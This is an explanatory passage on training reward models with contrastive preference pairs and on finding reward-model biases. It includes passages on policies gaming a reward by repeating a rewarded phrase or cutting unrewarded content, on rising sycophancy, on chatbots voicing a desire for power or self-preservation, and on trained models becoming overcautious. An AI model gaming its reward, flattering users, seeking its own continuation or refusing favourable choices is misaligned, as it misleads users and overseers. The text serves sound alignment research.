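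On science and engineering questions, the two sets with an incorrect rejected answer scored 57.3% and 57.1%, compared with 56.7% and 56.6% for the two sets with a correct one. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers slightly better than learning to imitate good reasoning, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence for this.

Both studies train policies directly on the pairs, so neither measures what a separate reward model would learn. A reward model trained to prefer wrong answers might well score wrong answers higher on new problems, even if DPO on the same pairs made a policy slightly better at mathematics. The practical lesson still applies to both reward models and policies. If a policy becomes more candid after training on candour pairs, the designer should repeat the training with reversed labels before attributing the change to the contrast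 between the paired responses. Reversing the labels gave the opposite result in the heading experiment but nearly the same result in the mathematics experiment.

### New ways of expressing the attribute

Before reward models became common, researchers tried a similar technique on text classifiers. They asked people to make small edits that changed an example's correct label, then trained the classifiers on both the original and edited versions. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examined why this helped less than hoped.

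Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from a sentence about a lady and her two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false, and so does changing "two" to "three". If every edit changes a verb, a classifier can get all the edited examples right by looking only at verbs, and then fail on examples where the number is wrong.

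Joshi and He first demonstrate the problem in a linear model with robust features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features, whose relation to it may change at test time. An edit flips the label and moves robust features to the values typical of the new label. If the edits move all the robust features, the spurious ones appear equally often with both labels, and least-squares regression correctly gives them a weight of zero. But if the edits move only some of the robust features, the others also appear equally often with both labels, and the model ignores them too.

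In their Proposition 1, incomplete edits increase the error, compared with no edits, if the edited features carry less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, of the robust signal. A signal's strength is the squared length of its features' mean vector. The proposition applies when the robust and spurious signals each have a total strength of 1 and every feature has unit variance around its mean. The error is the average squared difference from a model that uses only the robust features, on data where the spurious ones carry no information.

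The published threshold seems too high. Under the stated assumptions, the error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits, so incomplete edits increase the error only when a is below 0.5. When a is 0.6, for example, they reduce it from 0.167 to 0.125. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because edits that cover less than half of the signal increase the error.

The next experiment used a real classifier, RoBERTa. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either all ordinary or half originals and half edits of a single kind. The table gives accuracy in percent on test examples made with each kind of edit.

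| Trained on | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negations | Deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on insertions but only 55.0% on negations, where training on ordinary examples gave 69.3%. The edited data beat the ordinary data in only four of the 15 cases where the training and test edits differed. Phrase swaps account for three of those, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others.

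On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, the edited data instead did better in 10 of 12 such cases. Each training set for this task contained 683 edited examples among 9,427, so most of the data was still ordinary. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that edits do more harm when they replace ordinary examples than when they make up a small part of a large set.

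Using more kinds of edit also helped. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 and added kinds of edit one at a time, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Adding more edits of the same few kinds was less useful. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better than edited data on the sentence task.

In ordinary data, sentences containing "not" or "no" are usually contradictions, and the human editors even strengthened this spurious association. Accuracy on cases where the association does not hold fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on one test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another.

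In a candour dataset, different ways of expressing doubt correspond to different kinds of edit. An answer can use "may", give the number of patients, mention that another team failed to repeat the result, or describe what the trials didn't measure. A thousand pairs spread over these forms should generalize better than a thousand that only add "may". Crome's gains on reWordBench are only partial evidence for this, because paraphrasing a good answer doesn't test whether the reward model recognizes the same quality in an unfamiliar form.

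*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* has a more relevant test, although again with policies. It takes decisions like those in the benchmark and changes the format, for example by placing the choice inside a longer document, replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely", requiring a tool call, or asking the model to divide a budget. On the two Qwen models, policies trained on the benchmark's own format, including the DPO ones, made the intended choice 46% to 57% of the time across four such changes, while the best students trained with a constitution averaged 90% and 95%. On the Gemma models, the format-trained policies did as well as the constitution-trained students or better. When there was no menu of options, they often answered in their training template anyway and put the whole budget into the gamble.

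### Whether the classifier result carries over to reward models

In theory, a reward model trained on minimal pairs should avoid the problem that Joshi and He describe. Their classifier receives the original and the edited text as separate examples with opposite labels. Features the edit left unchanged appear once with each label, so the classifier learns that they are uninformative. A reward model receives both texts as one example and learns only from the differences between them.

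Suppose two answers about the supplement are both accurate, but only the first is candid. A linear classifier that labels single answers good or bad starts with a weight of 2.0 on accuracy and zero on candour, so it gives both answers a 0.88 probability of being good. If the first is labelled "good" and the second "bad", the update to the accuracy weight is η × (0.12 − 0.88), which lowers it by 0.076 when η is 0.1. A Bradley–Terry model that starts with the same weights keeps its accuracy weight at 2.0, because the two answers are equally accurate.

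So the classifier result should apply most directly to judges that assess one response at a time, like the small judges that Zangooei and colleagues trained. For a reward model trained on pairs, any harm to other attributes must have another cause, and the linear example suggests several.

One is a change in the mix of data. With the regularization penalty from the earlier candour example (λ = 0.1), training on only the ordinary accuracy pairs gives an accuracy weight of about 1.17. If candour pairs make up half of the dataset, the weight is about 0.87, because the penalty is the same but half as many pairs raise the weight. In the extreme case, Pathmanathan and Huang trained on new pairs alone and their reward model fell almost to chance, though their pairs also contradicted its existing rankings.

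Correlation between attributes can also slow what a reward model learns about attributes other than the chosen one. In many ordinary pairs, the better response is both more accurate and more candid. If contrastive pairs have already raised the candour weight to 4, the model gives the better response a probability of 0.98 before learning anything about accuracy. The update to the accuracy weight is then 0.018η, where η is the learning rate, instead of the 0.5η it would be with a candour weight of zero. Unintended differences within the contrastive pairs can do more direct damage. For example, if each candid rewrite loses practical details, the model can learn to prefer responses without them.

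Tie pairs are meant to push weights towards zero, so they do harm whenever the two responses differ in something that matters. If a designer labels a paraphrase as a tie but the paraphrase is harder to follow, the reward model learns to give less weight to clarity.

Generalization through shared representations is the hardest to predict. The linear calculation doesn't show whether training on candour increases or decreases a real model's response to accuracy, or by how much.

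A designer could measure these effects with three reward models. The first trains on 10,000 ordinary pairs, the second on the same pairs plus 1,000 candour pairs, and the third on 9,000 ordinary pairs plus the 1,000 candour pairs. All three score pairs that differ only in accuracy. If the third does worse than the first but the second doesn't, the loss of ordinary data is the likely cause. If both do worse, the candour pairs are interfering. Repeating the experiment with less carefully matched candour pairs would show how much of the interference comes from unintended differences.

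### Held-out attributes

A reward model that receives a written principle as input can apply principles it wasn't trained on, as RewardAnything did. An ordinary reward model receives no written principle. In the linear example, training it on pairs that differ in candour doesn't change its weight on flattery.

Real models do change in ways that their training didn't target. All four models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* became more willing to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, although the constitutions were about risk, not time. Changes in other dispositions, such as a desire for power, were smaller or inconsistent, and average scores on a test of general knowledge changed by no more than 1.5 points. A designer who tested only attitudes to risk would have missed the shift towards quick rewards, which isn't an obvious consequence of disliking risk. This training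 used no pairs, so it shows that such side effects are possible but doesn't tell us how often contrastive pairs cause them.

Training on pairs with broad differences may generalize further than training on minimal pairs. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues took every rejected answer from the same small model and the chosen answers from increasingly capable ones. A judge rated both answers on five qualities of reasoning, each on a five-point scale. As the chosen answers came from more capable models, the average gap in how well each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points, and the gaps in the other four qualities grew too. Scores on science questions and programming rose as the gaps widened, but scores on mathematics, the subject of the training problems, barely changed.

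Two responses that differ in five qualities can teach a reward model all five, and perhaps others that nobody rated, but the designer can't choose which ones it learns. Because a minimal pair differs only in the chosen attribute, it gives the designer control over what the model learns but is less likely to have helpful side effects. One compromise is to use broad pairs for general quality and minimal pairs for the few attributes that the broad pairs miss or get wrong.

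Lee and colleagues also found that they could discard most of the broad pairs. The 5,000 pairs that differed most on any one of the five qualities gave nearly the same accuracy on hard mathematics as all 16,500, within 0.65 points of 60%. Selecting pairs by how well the steps followed from each other was the most reliable.

### A policy trained on the reward

Even a reward model that does well in tests on new prompts, degrees, expressions and attributes can train a bad policy. The tests use responses written or collected in advance, while training moves the policy towards responses that score higher than any of them.

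Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 points each time an answer uses the phrase "the evidence is limited". In the test pairs, no answer uses the phrase more than once, and the answers that use it are more candid, so the model ranks them correctly. But a policy could lose 2 points by misreporting the trials and gain 3 by repeating the phrase ten times. The heading experiment shows that policies do go to such extremes, although it used DPO, without a separate reward model.

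Optimizing harder can also reverse an improvement, as it did when Crome chose from 32 responses instead of two. So the designer has to check the policy itself, however accurate the reward model is on pairs.

The easiest check is to have the reward model choose the best of 2, 8, 32 and 128 responses, and have people or a separate judge rate the winners for candour and accuracy. If candour rises and accuracy holds up to 128, the designer can go on to reinforcement learning with some confidence. If accuracy starts to fall at 32, the candour weight is probably too high or the model is rewarding a stock phrase. Reading 20 of the winning responses will usually show which is the cause.

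### Designing a generalization test

A useful test changes one thing at a time. If the prompts, the form of expression and the writer all change together, a low score doesn't tell the designer which pairs to add. For candour, the tests could look like this:

| What changes | Training pairs | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Questions about supplements | Questions about pension funds and car repairs |
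| Degree | Levels 2 and 3 of the migraine answer | All five levels, plus the version with needless doubt |
| Expression | "May" and numbers of patients | Descriptions of what the trials didn't measure |
| Attribute | Candour | Pairs that differ only in accuracy, or only in flattery |
| Writer | Rewritten responses | Responses from a policy trained on the reward |

The designer also needs new pairs that match the training pairs in every respect. Without them, the designer can't tell whether a model failed to learn the lesson or failed to generalize it, as with the three models that barely responded to the risk-aversion pairs.

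Each test should include cases where more of the attribute is worse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* includes 64 decisions where the favourable gamble is the right choice. The best Gemma-4-31B student did very well on the main benchmark but was too cautious on all 64. Settled medical questions can serve as such cases in a test of candour.

The trained model should be compared with one that had similar training without the relevant contrast. The risk-aversion paper included a constitution about an unrelated character, who looks after a small mineral museum and never mentions risk. Training on it nearly doubled Gemma-4-12B's share of risk-averse choices at medium stakes, from 18.0% to 34.5%. Anyone comparing only with the untrained model would have attributed that increase to training in risk aversion. For a reward model, suitable controls are a model trained on the same number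 of additional ordinary pairs and one trained on the same candour pairs with random labels.

The designer can hold out each form of expression in turn. With five ways of expressing doubt, for example, this means training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each has been held out once. Any one form might be unusually easy or resemble something in training, and comparing the five results shows how much the test result depends on which form was held out.

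Small tests can't detect modest changes. With the 64 to 70 items in each of the risk-aversion paper's format tests, the 95% interval typically extends about 8.5 points either side of the estimate. Scoring responses takes little compute, so a designer can use 1,000 pairs, which narrows the interval to about 2.5 points either side at 80% accuracy. It narrows further when two reward models score the same pairs and the designer compares only the pairs on which they disagree. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, so the designer should train each reward model with at least three random seeds.

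The test set should exist before training starts, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. If the reward model fails on answers that show candour by describing what the trials didn't measure, the designer will add pairs of that kind to the training data. Testing whether the next version generalizes will then require a form of candour that is in neither the old pairs nor the new ones.

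## Whether the method only lengthens a list chosen by its designers

Each failed test of generalization gives the designer another form of candour to write pairs for. The same thing can happen with whole attributes. A team that teaches its reward model about candour may later discover that it rewards flattery, make pairs for that, and then discover something else. This suggests an objection to the whole method:

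1. To make a contrastive pair, someone has to name the attribute in which the two responses differ.
2. An attribute that nobody has named gets no training signal.
3. A policy trained hard on the reward can sacrifice an attribute that gets no signal.
4. Adding pairs for a newly named attribute therefore moves the gap somewhere else without closing it.

The claim that a reward model gets no signal about unlisted attributes is too strong. Contrastive pairs usually supplement thousands of ordinary pairs, whose responses differ in many unlisted ways, some of which correlate with the preference labels. A pretrained reward model also responds to attributes that the labels don't cover, which can help or hurt. The objection fully applies only when an attribute hardly varies in the ordinary pairs, has no contrastive pairs of its own, and gets no useful response from the pretrained model.

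### What happens to an attribute the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such sacrifices with an AI system that acts for a person in a world with limited resources. The person cares about many attributes of that world, but the system's reward covers only some of them. The paper proves necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. When those conditions hold, this happens even if the reward covers 99 attributes out of 100.

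For example, suppose an answer about migraine has a 200-word limit and its usefulness is ln(f) + ln(u), where f is the number of words about what the trials found and u is the number about what remains uncertain. The first few words on either subject are then worth more than later ones. The reward counts only f, and the policy starts with 50 words on each subject.

| Stage of training | Findings (f) | Uncertainty (u) | Reward | Usefulness |
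| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| Answer reaches the word limit | 150 | 50 | 150 | 8.92 |
| Later | 190 | 10 | 190 | 7.55 |
| Later still | 199 | 1 | 199 | 5.29 |

At first the policy improves the answer by adding findings. Once the answer is full, each extra word about findings replaces one about uncertainty. Usefulness drops below its starting level when u is under about 13, and falls without limit as u approaches zero. If the designer rewards u as well, the policy can cut the next attribute that competes for space, such as a plain-language explanation.

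The assumption that the reward completely ignores omitted attributes may not hold for a pretrained reward model. Suppose the reward is ln(f) + 0.1 × ln(u), which gives uncertainty a tenth of its proper weight. The highest-scoring answer then has 18 words about uncertainty and a usefulness of 8.10, still better than at the start. So a weak response in the right direction can be enough, provided it is strongest when the attribute is nearly absent. A constant bonus per word is not enough, because with a reward of f + 0.5u, the policy gains half a point for every word it moves from uncertainty to findings, until u is zero. And if the pretrained reward model already penalises candour, the policy is rewarded for removing the words about uncertainty even before it runs out of space.

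The theorem also requires attributes to compete for something limited. Findings and uncertainty compete for space under a word limit, but correct spelling doesn't make a text less candid. Developers also don't optimize indefinitely, so the theorem's limit is far from ordinary practice. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. But a policy can do harm long before reaching that limit, as the rise in sycophancy in Beigi and colleagues' experiment shows.

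Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two changes to the setup that can lead to better outcomes. In one, the reward can refer to the full state of the world, including attributes the person hasn't listed. The KL penalty is a rough equivalent, because it discourages every change in the policy's output, whether or not the change affects a listed attribute. It preserves unlisted attributes only at the level the starting policy had, and it also discourages improvements.

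In the other, the person updates the reward over time. Lengthening a list is one way to do this, so it can be worthwhile even if the list is never complete. Whether it succeeds depends on when the designer notices the problem. In the example, this has to happen while u is falling from 50 words to 13, because below 13 the answer is worse than before training.

### One principle for everything

According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the problem is that people care about many attributes and would probably forget some. A designer could respond with a principle general enough to cover them all.

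In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether one general principle could replace a list of specific ones. Human feedback may not remove some subtle behaviors, such as a chatbot stating a desire for power or self-preservation. Feedback from a model that followed written principles about these behaviors prevented the chatbot from expressing them. The researchers then tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest dialogue models generalized from it and became harmless assistants that stated no interest in power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

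The experiment is good evidence that a judge can apply a principle to attributes the principle doesn't mention. It is weaker evidence about attributes nobody has thought of, because the researchers had to think of the desire for power before they could test for it.

Broad principles can also miss specific faults. When Sun and colleagues gave their reward model general principles about helpfulness, it usually preferred answers that praised themselves and ranked only 17.3% of the test pairs correctly. A new principle against self-praise raised this to 89.8%, but somebody had to read the policy's outputs first to know it was needed. A broader appeal to humanity's interests might have done better than the principles about helpfulness.

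A judge can't find a difference in candour between two equally overconfident answers, however broad the principle it applies. The designer could instead put the principle into two opposite prompts, one asking for the answer that is best for humanity and the other for the worst. The model would then determine which attributes vary. It might make the bad answer false, rude and dangerous as well, so that candour is only a small part of the difference.

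### Letting a model name the attributes

A designer can ask a language model what makes an answer good, as Crome does for each question. The alternative is to show the model labelled pairs and ask what separates the better response from the worse one. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this second approach.

The researchers start with 3,000 labelled pairs. A large Qwen3 model diagnoses each response, quoting the passages that support its findings. It then uses the two diagnoses to write a rubric, a short set of rules that accounts for the difference between the responses. A judge applies the rubric to the pair, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the judge picks the response originally labelled better. They then train an 8-billion-parameter model on the surviving rubrics to write rubrics for new pairs.

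The table gives accuracy in percent for an 8-billion-parameter judge without further training. In the middle row, the rubric writer learned from rubrics that the large model had written in one step, without diagnosing the responses first. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Judge's instructions | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
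| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Rubric based on diagnoses | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 |

One-step rubrics help mainly on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, where style can favour the worse answer, they add 0.3 points, while rubrics based on diagnoses add 11.4.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. A user asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language. A generic rubric requires the answer to call it mainly a front-end language, mention Node.js and explain both uses. Both answers do all this, so the judge compares their structure instead and picks the longer one, which breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric requires a complete answer, and the judge picks the correct one when using it.

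CDRRM's instructions require every hard rule to distinguish between the two responses in a pair. A model needs such rules to judge the pair, but a designer looking for a missing attribute needs to find one on which the responses don't differ. If candour is equal within every pair, no rule about candour can meet the requirement.

The instructions also narrow the search by suggesting eight dimensions, including factual accuracy, safety and conciseness, and forbidding any requirement that goes beyond the user's request. Candour is not one of the eight, though a model might treat an overstated claim as inaccurate. If raters chose the overconfident answer, a rubric that favoured candour would pick the other one, and the filter would discard that rubric for disagreeing with the original labels.

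Asking a model directly avoids these limits, because its answer doesn't have to depend on any pair. A model that writes overconfident answers might still mention candour when asked what a good medical answer needs. But longer lists don't necessarily cover more. Liu and colleagues found that most examples in an existing dataset of rubrics had at least seven criteria. Removing a few criteria at random before training changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

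A designer could combine the two approaches by having a model generate a long list of attributes, having a judge rate both responses in a sample of existing pairs on each one, and making contrastive pairs for the attributes on which the responses rarely differ. The list would still depend on which attributes the model generates.

### Discovering biases in a reward model

A designer can investigate what a trained reward model rewards instead of asking what matters in a good answer. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, the explainer, to read two responses and suggest behaviors that earned one of them the higher score. To check a suggestion, another model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers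 then use DPO to train the explainer to prefer suggestions that pass this check to those that fail.

For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for Jiang and colleagues' method, which chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The open-ended search is clearly better, but the test is lenient because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two results were independent, 25% would pass.

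He and colleagues treat a behavior as a potential bias if it meets two conditions:

- It comes from a pair on which the reward model and people preferred different responses.
- It passes the checks in both directions.

GPT-5.5 then merges and filters the candidates. The process produced a list of six biases from 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, adding loosely related material, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty.

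These conditions exclude two kinds of attribute that a designer may care about. If raters and the reward model both prefer confident answers, they won't disagree, so the first condition fails. If the reward model doesn't respond to candour, adding or removing it won't change the score, so the second fails. The method can therefore find attributes with the wrong weight, but not attributes with no weight. In the running example, it could reveal a candour weight of −1 if some pairs differed in candour and people chose the candid answer, but it couldn't reveal a weight of 0.

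The explainer draws candidate biases from differences between the responses in scored pairs, so the choice of pairs limits what it can suggest. The wording of its prompt may steer it too. He and colleagues don't give the explainer a fixed list of biases, but the prompt mentions length, prestige language and confidence as examples of shortcuts, and three of the six discovered biases closely match those examples. The explainer's training data also includes two collections chosen to cover known kinds of reward hacking.

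The bias about uncertainty shows that someone still has to decide how a discovered attribute should affect the reward. In the paper's example, a user says that a model's accuracy should be about 70%, varying by about two points between runs, and asks what to expect. The biased answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", which nothing in the question supports. It is reasonable to penalize invented precision, but if precise statements of uncertainty appear only in rejected responses, the reward model may also learn to penalize "between 68% and 72%", which would be the candid answer.

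To correct the biases, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add them to the rejected responses in preference pairs. They fine-tuned each of three reward models on 528 to 811 of these pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. They trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test for biases, while JudgeBench tests general ability. Each cell gives accuracy in percent before fine-tuning, after training on ordinary pairs, and after training on the mixture.

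| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 | 70.2; 74.8; 77.8 | 62.6; 65.1; 70.4 | 58.6; 59.4; 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2; 76.2; 78.7 | 69.0; 70.1; 74.5 | 63.5; 61.6; 62.2 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9; 77.6; 78.0 | 75.8; 76.4; 76.6 | 70.7; 71.5; 70.3 |

The discovered biases helped, but ordinary pairs alone produced about 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the bias pairs accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork, which started with the highest scores, gained less than half a point beyond the control on either test.

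### Searching the data for shortcuts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches a dataset for surface patterns that predict its labels. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another. For a trained classifier, it then edits the pattern out of some examples and measures whether the classifier's predictions change.

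One experiment, on online comments labelled for toxicity and for eight demographic identities, gives a rough idea of how much such a search can miss. UNMASK selected ten patterns without using the identity labels, and these recovered six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words recovered none. The missing two may have fallen just outside the top ten, but a designer searching for unknown attributes would have no list to check the results against.

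Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference data. They found that in one subset, length and formatting often distinguished rejected responses, and in the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. None of the 95 candidates survived in the subset on following precise instructions.

This experiment tested no reward model, so its findings describe only the benchmark. A pattern in the data doesn't always influence a model trained on it. In another dataset, which labels whether one sentence follows from another, a pattern multiplied the odds of one label by 10, but testing did not show that either of the two classifiers relied on it.

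UNMASK requires each pattern to be a piece of code, which makes the patterns easy to check but limits what it can find. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. For example, a simple pattern can count how often an answer uses "may", but can't determine whether the evidence justifies the doubt.

### Choosing from a list of known biases

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, automate the choice of which known biases to correct. Their list includes length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. For each attribute, they find a direction c in the reward model's internal representations that varies with it. They then replace the weights w of the final linear layer with

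w − λ × (w·c / c·c) × c

The fraction measures how much of w points along c, and λ sets how much of that to remove. With λ = 1, the new weights have no component along c, so moving a response's representation in that direction no longer changes its score. (The published formula also adds a small constant to avoid division by zero.)

For each new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly they influence the scores, then applies one or more of the corresponding edits. It doesn't need preference labels for this step. A sample of 100 responses per subset led to the same choice as the full dataset 89% of the time.

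Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On pairs where style conflicts with human preference, the average rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is about chance, though individual models ranged from 39.7% to 69.6%. As with Kim and colleagues' correction for length, removing a misleading preference doesn't necessarily teach the model to recognize the better answer.

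Policies trained with the edited reward models were also less sycophantic. A judge rated a Llama policy's sycophancy at 0.03 when it was trained with an edited reward model, compared with 0.11 with the original, and its quality hardly changed. A Qwen policy became less sycophantic, and its quality improved slightly.

BiasReducer can adapt its corrections to a dataset, but it can't select an attribute missing from its list. It is also designed to reduce a model's dependence on an attribute, so it might move an inherited weight on candour from −1 towards 0. To make that weight positive, the designer would still need labels favouring candour.

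### Pairs that name no attribute

Designers can build some useful pairs without a list of attributes. Geng and colleagues treated a 3B model's answers as better than a 1.5B model's, without specifying what made them better. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn about anything the larger model does consistently better, including qualities that nobody has described.

The reward model would also learn from any attribute on which the stronger model is worse. Suppose the stronger model's answers are better than the weaker model's by 1 in accuracy and 0.5 in clarity, but worse by 0.2 in candour because its developers trained it on ratings that favoured firm answers. If the reward model's weights start at zero, they grow in proportion to these differences. When it scores the stronger model's answers two points higher, the weights are 1.55 on accuracy, 0.78 on clarity and −0.31 on candour.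 If the two models are equally overconfident, the candour weight stays at zero.

Models trained on similar text and preference data probably share many faults. Pairing models from different developers would introduce more differences, but some, such as formatting and favourite phrases, would be irrelevant. Some searches for reward-model failures also work without a named attribute, but Adv-RM, for example, can find only failures on which its two reward models disagree.

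Reducing the influence of an unknown bad attribute is easier than teaching an unknown good one. Crome's tie pairs can reduce a bad attribute's influence without anyone identifying it, because the designer only has to know that neither answer should be preferred. Raising the weight on an unknown good attribute requires some label that favours the response with more of it.

### What a longer list can reach

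Some attributes are missing from the list only because nobody thought of them. Once a person, a model or a search has identified one, the designer can make pairs for it by prompting or rewriting. Each added attribute may also improve generalization, as adding more kinds of edits did for Joshi and He's classifiers, although reward models may behave differently. The main difficulty is finding the attribute before the policy has lost too much of it.

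Other attributes, such as consistency, don't appear in any single response. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that the supplement works and tells another, who has the same question and circumstances, that it doesn't. Each answer might look reasonable alone, so adding consistency to the list doesn't solve this if the reward model scores each response separately.

Suppose two users each receive the answer "yes" or "no", and we score each combination by adding the scores of its two answers. The totals for (yes, yes) and (no, no) have the same sum as the totals for (yes, no) and (no, yes), because both sums contain the same four scores. The two consistent combinations therefore can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones.

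To teach a reward model about attributes that a single answer can't show, the designer has to change what the model scores. For consistency across users, each side of a preference pair could contain answers to several users, with only one side consistent. Calibration also requires a collection of answers on each side, because a single answer can't show whether claims made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Gradual effects, such as a user becoming dependent on a chatbot's advice, may require pairs of conversations that last for weeks, which cost more to make and are harder to judge.

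People can also name attributes that no available judge can use to rank responses. Everyone wants a mathematical proof to be correct, but a long proof may be too difficult for the judge to check. Building the pair can sometimes supply the label, because inserting an error into a correct proof makes it worse even if the judge can't find the error. This doesn't help to rank two new proofs written by a policy, and a reward model that detects inserted errors may miss the ones a policy makes naturally.

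The migraine example has a similar limit. Doctors can tell whether an answer overstates the published trials, but if those trials misreported their results, the doctors can't use them to tell whether the supplement works. Adding "accuracy about the supplement's true effect" to the list would name the right attribute, but the designer would still need better evidence to label the pairs.
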